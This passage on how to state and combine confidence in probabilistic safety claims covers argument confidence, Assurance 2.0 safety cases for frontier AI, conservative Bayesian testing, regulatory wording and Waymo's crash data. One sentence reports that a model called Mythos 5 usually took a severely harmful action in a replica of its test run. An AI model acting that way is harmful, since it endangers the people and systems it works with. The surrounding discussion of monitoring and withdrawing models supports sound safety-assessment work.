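With ε at one in a million and c at 95%, the limit is 0.050001, or about 5%. Proving an ε of one in a billion instead changes only the sixth decimal place. To support an overall risk of one in a million in this way, the engineer would need more than 99.9999% confidence in the argument.

If a guarantee is estimated from data, adding δ makes the limit ε + δ + (1 − c). The δ term covers the chance of an unlucky draw of data, while 1 − c includes doubt about whether the draws were independent.

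### When a failed argument does little harm

The 5% limit assumes that the system is certain to fail if the argument is flawed, which is usually far too pessimistic. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as the lane vehicle's certificate did when the noise rose to 0.11 metres. If the engineer can show that the system's failure probability is at most r even when the argument is flawed, the limit falls to cε + (1 − c)r.

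Suppose she is 95% confident that the noise on this road has a standard deviation of at most 0.10 metres, and certain that it is at most 0.15. The exponential certificate gives ε = 0.0055, and adding up the steps at the higher noise gives r = 0.37. The overall limit is 0.95 × 0.0055 + 0.05 × 0.37, or about 0.024. Replacing the certificate with the tighter bound of 0.0013 would lower the limit to 0.020. Keeping the original certificate but measuring the wind until she was 99% confident would lower it to 0.009, so she would do better to spend her time measuring the wind than tightening the bound.

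Estimating r requires separate evidence that does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. In the network example, r could not have been small, because Mythos 5 usually took a severely harmful action in the replica of its test run.

### Risks smaller than the chance of a mistake

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to catastrophes. In its example, a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the total probability, making it about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would be much more likely to have been flawed than sound.

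The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which implies that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, although error rates may be lower in the hard sciences.

They divide argument confidence into three factors:

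c = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Each factor has failed in the past. Theory failed when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

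For the guarantees in the earlier sections, checking a proof by machine improves only the last factor. If the three factors are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99, argument confidence is 93.1%, and a perfect calculation would raise it to 94.1%.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies under cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected calculation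 put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which is still within the original bound.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, (1 − c)r must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even with an argument confidence of 99.99%, r would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low value, but they had no good estimate of r themselves, so their calculation does not establish that the collider was too dangerous. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at this collider. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total probability of disaster, which depends almost entirely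 on (1 − c)r.

One objection is that an error in the argument could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, so almost any plausible value of r raises the total. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the estimate is still about one in ten million.

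### Seven components at 99.3%

Ord and colleagues estimate argument confidence from the error rates of whole papers. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby instead present a method for assessing an argument piece by piece. An author divides the main claim into subclaims until each one rests directly on evidence. A *side-claim* states the conditions under which a step in the argument is valid, and reviewers search for *defeaters*, or reasons a step might fail.

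Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for a frontier AI model, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to deploy. The case argues that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test for types of attack that do not exist yet, so part of the case relies on a quick response. It claims that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This has three subclaims:

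- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim is false.

Each of the three subclaims depends on its evidence and on a side-claim, which makes six components. The seventh is a side-claim for the step that combines the subclaims. Barrett and colleagues first used illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three subclaims given their evidence. Multiplying all seven values gave an overall confidence of about 20%. They then asked what would be needed to reach 95%. If every component has the same confidence p, then p⁷ = 0.95 and p is 99.3%. Adding the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences gives almost the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.71% add up to 5%.

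Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence in a safety argument to be very hard to reach, especially when the argument makes predictions about the future. Their example was also only a fragment of a safety case. In a case with 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

Both calculations assume *conjunction*, meaning that the conclusion needs every component to be true. An eighth component at 99.3% would so lower the total to 94.3%, even if the author added it to make the case more thorough. A short case that leaves its assumptions unstated can therefore score higher than a careful one.

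Multiplication also assumes that the components are independent. In practice the same budget and the same team may affect all three subclaims, so they may tend to fail together. If the seven doubts coincided completely, overall confidence would be 99.3% and not 95%. Adding up the doubts is safe either way, because the chance that at least one component is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of this method too, but it does not need it.)

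In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both give very low results for large cases, whatever the argument's structure. For the seven-day response, however, they find that multiplying the confidences in the subclaims is exactly right. Each stage starts from the success of the previous one, so the confidence in it is already conditional on that success. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that all three stages succeed.

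### Separate lines of argument

Confidence can also rise as an argument grows, if the author adds a second reason to believe the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of showing that a program contains no unreachable code. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is the chance that both fail, which is 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

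With one argument at 95% confidence for each of the seven components, overall confidence would be 70%. Adding a second independent argument at 95% for each would cut the doubt about each component from 5% to 0.25% and raise overall confidence to about 98%.

The two arguments may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that they are, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, but an extra argument should not make the claim less credible. The multiplication leaves no confidence in the claim if independence fails. If only independence is in doubt, testing still provides 95% confidence in that case, so the combination formula gives at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

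Shared assumptions are a greater problem. Suppose an engineer has 4% doubt about the lane vehicle's noise model and 1% doubt about the proof, for a total of about 5%. If a colleague independently proves the same bound by another method, the doubt about the proof falls to 0.01%, but the total falls only to about 4% because both proofs use the same noise model. Clean trips on the real road would help more because they don't depend on that model.

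In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments, based on different physics, that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. First, any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument applies if the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of the arguments, but they wanted further work before relying on it.

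### What testing can add

Testing can put an upper limit on the risk in the failing case because it needs no model of how the system works, but it takes too long for very small risks. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel.

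*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites two classic 1993 articles on this problem. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software in this way is infeasible. The paper cites the other, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini on ultra-high dependability, for the point that Bayesian inference can ease the difficulty, because an assessor can combine test results with other reasons to trust the software.

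A Bayesian assessor needs a prior over every possible failure rate, and few people can justify a complete one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the parts that the assessor can justify, and gives the least favourable result among all priors that agree with those parts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this result as the smallest confidence that an assessor with those beliefs can have after the tests.

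Suppose an engineer is 90% confident, perhaps because of a proof, that a piece of software never fails, and has no view on how often it fails if that belief is wrong. Before any testing, the chance of 10,000 trips without a failure could be as low as 90%. If the software then completes 10,000 trips without a failure, what is the lowest possible chance that it does the same on the next 10,000?

If faulty software failed often, the test would almost certainly have exposed it, and if it failed extremely rarely, it would probably survive the next 10,000 trips too. The risk is highest in between, at about one failure in 14,000 trips. Even then, Salako and Muhammad's formula for such cases gives a 97.4% chance of another 10,000 clean trips. The test has reduced the risk over those trips from as much as 10% to at most 2.6%, even though the engineer has still assumed nothing about how often faulty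 software fails. Over the next 1,000 trips, the risk is at most 0.4%.

A single failure would reduce the guaranteed chance of further success to zero, however many successful trips there had been. It would prove that the software can fail, and the engineer's stated beliefs don't rule out a failure probability close to 1. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too conservative by pointing out that it follows from how little the engineer was willing to assert. To get a useful result after a failure, she would have to specify more of her prior.

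They also measure how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose software must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. A conservative assessor might keep only the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, namely below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. She then needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many. The least favourable prior consistent with those three probabilities puts nearly all its weight on a failure probability of about one in 4,200. Software that fails this rarely can pass a fairly long test but still has about a 1% chance of failing in the next 46 demands.

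The method lets an assessor assume less, but it still requires assumptions. The least favourable prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious about future demands may not be cautious about some other quantity. The standard calculation treats demands as independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. They also acknowledge that, for ultra-high reliability, the parts of the prior the assessor states will strongly influence the answer.

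### Should argument confidence be a number?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) makes the main case against such numbers. The two NASA researchers reviewed twelve published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Most proponents had supported their technique with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples with implausible answers and found them for nine of the twelve. In one, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Until then, decision-makers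 may trust a meaningless result because it looks rigorous.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method checks the logic of an argument before calculating anything. No reviewer would accept a hazard list with a 0.01% chance of being complete, so the argument would fail that check. This reply answers the example but not the demand for validation, since they too support their method with worked examples. The result also depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. By their own figures, three independent subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% give a total confidence of 61% if the conclusion needs all three, and 99.7% if each supports it separately. An assessor who mistook the first structure for the second would put the doubt at 0.3% instead of 39%.

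One reason to use numbers is that people can interpret verbal estimates differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when officials took "fair chance" to mean different things. Numbers also help an assessor see which doubts matter most and how much effort a low-risk system deserves. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

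Both sides can cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers were seriously concerned about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. The lesson could be that numbers lead people to disregard judgement, or that these numbers left out the chance that the analysis was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, but they use numbers to supplement logical review and the search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues also found credible numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case.

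A rough estimate of confidence in an argument is often enough to reject a claim. If an engineer can't put her confidence above 99%, and has no limit on the risk when the argument fails, then a bound of one in a million does not show that the system meets a requirement of one in a thousand, whether her confidence is 97% or 98%. Using such an estimate to approve a system is harder to justify, because the 99.3% for each component would have to be accurate. Checking that figure would take a long record of similar arguments and their outcomes, and safety cases for frontier AI are too new to have one.

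## Wording probabilistic claims for safety cases and deployment decisions

The person who decides whether to put the lane vehicle on the road may never read its proof. She will probably read one sentence about it, and she will have to guess the road, the period or the wind if that sentence omits them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition under which a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", and a probability alone identifies neither the application nor the environment.

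### A form for the claim

A complete claim needs ten entries, which the table gives for the lane vehicle. The release number, road, data set and expiry date are invented.

| Entry | Lane vehicle |
|---|---|
| System version | Steering release 1.0, which removes a tenth of the offset at each step |
| Operating conditions | Straight, dry road; each run starts at the lane centre |
| Unsafe event | An offset of 1 metre or more, on either side, at any step |
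| Horizon and unit of exposure | One run of 100 steps (ten seconds) |
| Certified bound | 0.022 per run |
| How the engineer obtained it | Barrier certificate exp(6.4(x² − 1)) with the additive rule |
| Sampling confidence | 99.9% that the noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.108 metres during recording (1,000 pushes, sample value 0.10) |
| Assumed limits on model error | Independent Gaussian pushes with mean 0 and standard deviation at most 0.11 metres; steering works as designed |
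| Argument confidence | 95%, by the engineer's own judgement |
| Events that end the claim | Any change to the steering; a monitor alarm; wind stronger than during recording; 12 months since recording |

The calculated bound is 0.0213. Rounding it to 0.021 is harmless when comparing methods, but in a formal claim it must be rounded up, because the proof does not establish a bound as low as 0.021.

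The entries for sampling confidence and model error cover different sources of uncertainty. The recorded pushes support a limit of 0.108 metres for the days of the recording. The allowance is 0.11 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.002 metres for later changes in the wind. Sampling confidence, however high, cannot show that this margin is wide enough.

Writers also have some choice between a strong claim and a well-supported one. Barrett and colleagues contrast "Deployed system does not pose any cyber-risk" with a limit on the probability of losses above a stated size, which is weaker but easier to defend. The lane vehicle's engineer has the same choice. She could claim 0.0055 on the assumption that the noise never exceeds 0.10, or 0.022 on the assumption that it never exceeds 0.11. If she is 90% confident in the argument for the first claim and 95% confident in the argument for the second,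 the second gives the lower limit on overall risk, about 0.07 instead of 0.11.

The last entry is the easiest to forget. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on frontier AI safety cases for justifying a system at deployment while barely addressing its development or later life. In established practice, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. If a claim lists the events that would invalidate it, the operator at least knows when to reopen the case.

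### Three sentences rewritten

**"99.9% safe."** Someone might say this of the lane vehicle in normal wind, where adding up the steps gives a failure probability of at most 0.00131 and so a safety probability of at least 99.87%. Rounding that to 99.9% removes almost a quarter of the permitted risk. The phrase could also refer to sampling confidence, or to the share of test runs that went well. A better version is:

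*Starting from the lane centre, release 1.0 has a probability of at most 0.00131 of being 1 metre or more off course at any of the next 100 steps, if the pushes are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 0.10 metres.*

The rewrite adds the event, the period and the assumed noise. Stating the period stops a reader from applying the figure to an hour of driving, over which the same vehicle has about a 26% chance of leaving its lane.

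**"Provably safe."** This describes a method without giving the result. For the lane vehicle, one possible result is:

*If no push exceeds 0.09 metres and the steering works as designed, release 1.0 never goes more than 0.9 metres off course from any start within that distance.*

The reworded claim adds the condition the proof depends on, so a reader can ask what, besides past records, rules out a larger push. The entry on method should also record who checked the proof, because several papers relied on the false theorem about safety with probability one before anyone corrected it.

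**"No failures in 10,000 tests."** This may be perfectly true, but it leaves the reader to work out what follows from it. A better version is:

*Release 1.0 completed 10,000 independent trips on dry roads without leaving its lane. The testers fixed the number of trips in advance. With 95% sampling confidence, its failure probability on trips like these is at most 0.0003.*

The rewrite turns the test record into a limit on the failure probability and describes the trips to which the limit applies. Fixing the number of trips in advance rules out restarting the count after each failure, and naming the release rules out adding up trips from several versions. With a failure probability of about 0.0008 per trip, the lane vehicle would have about one chance in 3,000 of completing 10,000 trips without a failure. If it did, the engineer would have to ask whether the test roads were calmer than those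 in her model.

### What regulators ask for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from a model. They may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

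Even the numerical format does not specify a time period. A 1% chance of disaster per year becomes about 5% over five years, so two developers who both report 1% may mean quite different risks. The format also has no separate place for sampling confidence or argument confidence.

The code is much stronger on the entries that technical papers tend to neglect. Before release, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions of the model, its expected uses and the assumptions behind the risk assessment. The report must also justify accepting the risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, the model gains new tools or abilities, or there is a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an updated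 report at least every six months.

Signatories must also leave a *safety margin* for what the assessment may have missed. The margin has to account for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people may get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It covers some of the same doubts as an ambiguity set and argument confidence, but the code does not specify how large it should be. The code mentions techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as an example of a possible safeguard, but does not require them.

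Aviation has a much more precise target. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that tenth equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

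This target specifies the event, the unit of exposure and the number. The manufacturer has to supply the rest for each design, and nobody can confirm 10⁻⁹ by testing alone. For software, engineers follow DO-178C, a standard that requires more rigorous development where a failure would be more serious. Barrett and colleagues call this support indirect because engineers rely on the standard instead of a measured probability. They point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide how much assurance is enough.

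Barrett and colleagues analysed a frontier model's safety case, which starts from a published template. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They recommend defining "unacceptable", for instance as more than an X% probability of losing over Y billion dollars. That definition would specify a probability and an event, but it would still need a time period.

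| Entry | EU code | Aviation target | Cyber-risk template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and conditions | Required in the report | Left to the manufacturer | Left to the developer |
| Unsafe event | Each identified large-scale risk | Loss of safe flight and landing | "Unacceptable" risk, undefined |
| Unit of exposure | Missing | One flight hour | Missing |
| Number | Optional | About 10⁻⁹ | Missing |
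| Limits on model error | Safety margin, of no fixed size | Left to the manufacturer | Left to the supporting argument |
| Argument confidence | Partly within the safety margin | Indirect, through standards | Assessed separately |
| Events that end the claim | Required in the report | Outside the target itself | Outside the main claim |

A developer could combine the strengths of these documents by stating an aviation-style rate for a named event and adding the code's list of conditions under which the claim would no longer hold. The rate is harder to establish for a general AI system because it requires either a credible model or a long record of use.

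### Waymo's 82% and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has such a record. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's published data, they were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023.

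Unlike a certified bound, this figure compares two observed rates, so it does not depend on a model of the car and its surroundings, but it describes miles already driven. A bound of 0.022 applies to every future run that meets its conditions, while Waymo's 0.67 is an average over the trips customers requested. Applying the 0.67 to next year's trips requires assuming that the cars, streets and traffic will be similar enough.

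The main result is based on about 182 Waymo crashes, so chance has little effect on it. Random variation in that count alone gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. The reported reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or death is 95%, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The same calculation gives an interval of about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

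The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's analysts raise the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

The figure changes again when a different unsafe event is counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two reductions do not conflict, because they cover different events and different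 numbers of miles.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier. In a separate incident, another Waymo car had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

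The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. The incidents happened on roads outside the comparison, and because none caused an injury, they would not have changed the figure even on a surface street. The regulator acted on a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone, which a count of injury crashes does not include. An analyst who wanted a probability for this hazard would need to define a different unsafe event, such as entering a closed construction zone.

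The regulator changed the claim's operating conditions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit and left the surface-street service unchanged. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The restriction will stay until the company can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

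The entry for system version is also weak, because the 271.3 million miles come from many software releases. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Waymo answers that researchers commonly pool versions when they study safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect so far, but it cannot rule out that the latest release is worse than the average. Waymo assesses each release before deployment under a separate safety case, rather than relying on the 82%, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process.

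### How people read probabilities

The words that the EU code allows have a poor record. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although all had agreed to the wording.

Fixed scales were meant to solve this problem. American intelligence agencies now use "very likely" for a probability of 80% to 95%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses it for 90% or more. Readers therefore need to know which scale applies, and many ignore the scale altogether. In experiments published in 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports. Readers took the probability phrases to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could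 consult its definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought their readings closer to the intended ones. A later study in 24 countries had similar results.

These scales are also too coarse for most safety claims. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%. It includes both a failure on one trip in 200 and aviation's one in a billion.

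Both fields separate the probability of an event from confidence in the analysis. The IPCC rates confidence by the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and uses different words for it than for probability. Under American intelligence guidance, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The claim form likewise has separate entries for the bound and the argument confidence, because a reader could easily mistake "95% confidence in a 2% risk" for a single figure.

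Executives and regulators may have little technical training, so Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting probabilistic claims to them in a diagram. It should rate separately the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. A short text should explain the diagram, and an evaluator can add a signed judgement stating which doubts she explored and what evidence would prove her wrong. Where possible, they recommend a curve showing the whole range of losses and their probabilities instead of a single figure, though they acknowledge that they could not produce one in their own analysis of cyber risk.

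Another recommendation is to state the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety. Patients are more likely to accept a drug when told it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when told it has a 10% chance of causing them. Stating the chance of harm is sensible for a safety decision, but it is still a choice of framing. Giving both counts avoids favouring either side, as in "at most 22 runs in 1,000 leave the lane, and at least 978 do not", which describes what the bound allows on average.

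Whatever format developers choose, Barrett and colleagues want them to test it on the intended audience, if possible in a randomised trial, and to keep its designers out of the evaluation. A clear diagram can leave an executive feeling informed but unable to use the information. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore propose assessing the decision-maker's understanding as well as the document. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also record what they do not understand and whether that matters.

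For the lane vehicle, a fair test would be to ask the decision-maker what happens to the bound if the wind gets stronger or the trip lasts an hour. She should also know which simplifications the argument relies on and whether they are "true enough" for the decision. Gaussian noise may be true enough for a claim of 0.022 over ten seconds, but it would be a poor basis for a claim of one in a billion, which depends almost entirely on rare, extreme gusts. The team worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

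### From a claim to a decision

A completed form is not enough to decide whether to deploy, because it does not include the severity of the event. Suppose an operator plans 10,000 runs of the lane vehicle. A bound of 0.022 allows up to 220 lane departures on average. On a closed test track with soft barriers, each might cost £50, for an expected total of up to £11,000. On a mountain road, a single departure could kill someone. The forms for these two cases would differ only in the operating conditions.

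A small individual risk adds up across a large *number of users*. At Waymo's observed rate, someone who rides 1,000 miles a year has about a 0.07% annual chance of being in an injury crash on those rides. Over its 271.3 million miles, the service was involved in about 182 injury crashes. A passenger may reasonably care most about the individual risk, while a city's hospitals may care most about the total number of crashes.

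A decision-maker also has to consider the alternatives. If human drivers leave the lane on 3% of runs, a vehicle with a bound of 2.2% is better than they are. If they leave it on 1% of runs, the bound doesn't show which is safer, because the vehicle's real failure probability may be well below 1%. A loose bound can therefore lead someone to reject the safer option. When the bound is too loose to compare the two, the decision-maker needs a tighter proof or an observed comparison like Waymo's.

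The comparison also depends on what the system replaces. At Waymo's rates, replacing one human-driven mile with 5.6 driverless miles would leave the number of injury crashes unchanged. A driverless trip needs a different benchmark if it replaces a bus ride or if nobody would otherwise have taken it.

People disagree about how much better a system should be than the alternative. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation in which deploying vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Reimer thinks that as robotaxis expand they will have to be "magnitudes safer", because people expect machines to do better than humans. The RAND study concerns the total number of injuries, while Reimer is talking about what the public will accept. Public acceptance can also affect the number of injuries, because an operator who ignores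 it may lose permission to run vehicles that would have prevented some.

Decision-makers should demand more evidence beforehand when a decision is hard to reverse. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within days. A company that serves an AI model from its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, and the EU code lists both as responses to an unacceptable risk. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the company can't get them back. The code's examples of safeguards include withholding the parameters at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. A reversible decision can rest on a weaker claim if someone is watching for events that should trigger a reversal and can act before serious harm occurs.

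Finally, someone has to bear the *remaining uncertainty*. With 95% argument confidence, the limit on the lane vehicle's overall risk is about 0.073, more than three times the certified bound. The passenger chose the ride, but a worker in a construction zone did not choose the risk and gets no benefit from it. Barrett and colleagues assume a decision-maker who picks the action with the greatest expected benefit. Because expected benefit adds everyone's gains and losses together, this rule may favour a deployment whose gains go to the company and its customers and whose risks fall on bystanders. Insurance and legal liability can move some of the cost back to the operator. The November order also puts the burden of proof on Waymo, which has to show that its cars can handle construction zones.

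### Fixed numerical thresholds

With fixed thresholds, regulators would make many of these judgements in advance. They would set a maximum probability for each type of harm, and a system that exceeded any maximum could not operate.

The main argument for setting a numerical risk limit in advance is that people make better rules when they don't yet know whom the rules will stop. A company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that its remaining risk is acceptable. A number set beforehand is harder to reinterpret and lets outsiders compare products. Barrett and colleagues call quantitative measurement the gold standard for risk thresholds, although they found it hard to achieve. Judging by aviation, a very demanding target can work when manufacturers have decades of data on components and an established way of combining them.

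However, a threshold is useful only if someone can check whether it has been met. If nobody can measure whether an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, developers who are required to report this number will report one they can't support. The EU code avoids the problem by requiring developers to define measurable *risk tiers* mainly in terms of what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a certain kind of attack. Evaluators can test these abilities directly, but estimating the probability of harm from them still takes judgement, and each developer defines its own tiers.

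Operators and designers can also meet a numerical limit in unhelpful ways. An operator whose vehicle has a bound of 0.022 per ten-second run meets a limit of 5% "per run", but the same certificate is vacuous over an hour. A designer may treat the limit as an allowance and use all of it to save money. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to turning safety arguments into fixed standards. Safety cases developed under regulation that sets goals and leaves the engineer to argue how a particular system meets them, and rigid rules remove that flexibility.

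Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a compromise with two thresholds. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these thresholds, an operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This keeps a firm upper limit but removes the incentive to stop just below it.

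For AI systems, an upper limit of this kind seems more useful for refusing deployments than for approving them. A developer who cannot credibly argue that the risk is below the limit fails, even if nobody knows the exact risk. A pass is harder to interpret because it depends on which number the regulator compares with the limit. If the limit were 0.05 per run, the lane vehicle would pass on its certified bound of 0.022 but fail on the 0.073 that includes doubt about the argument. A rule that specifies only the bound would reward engineers for optimistic assumptions, so the rule should also set a minimum standard for the evidence behind those assumptions.
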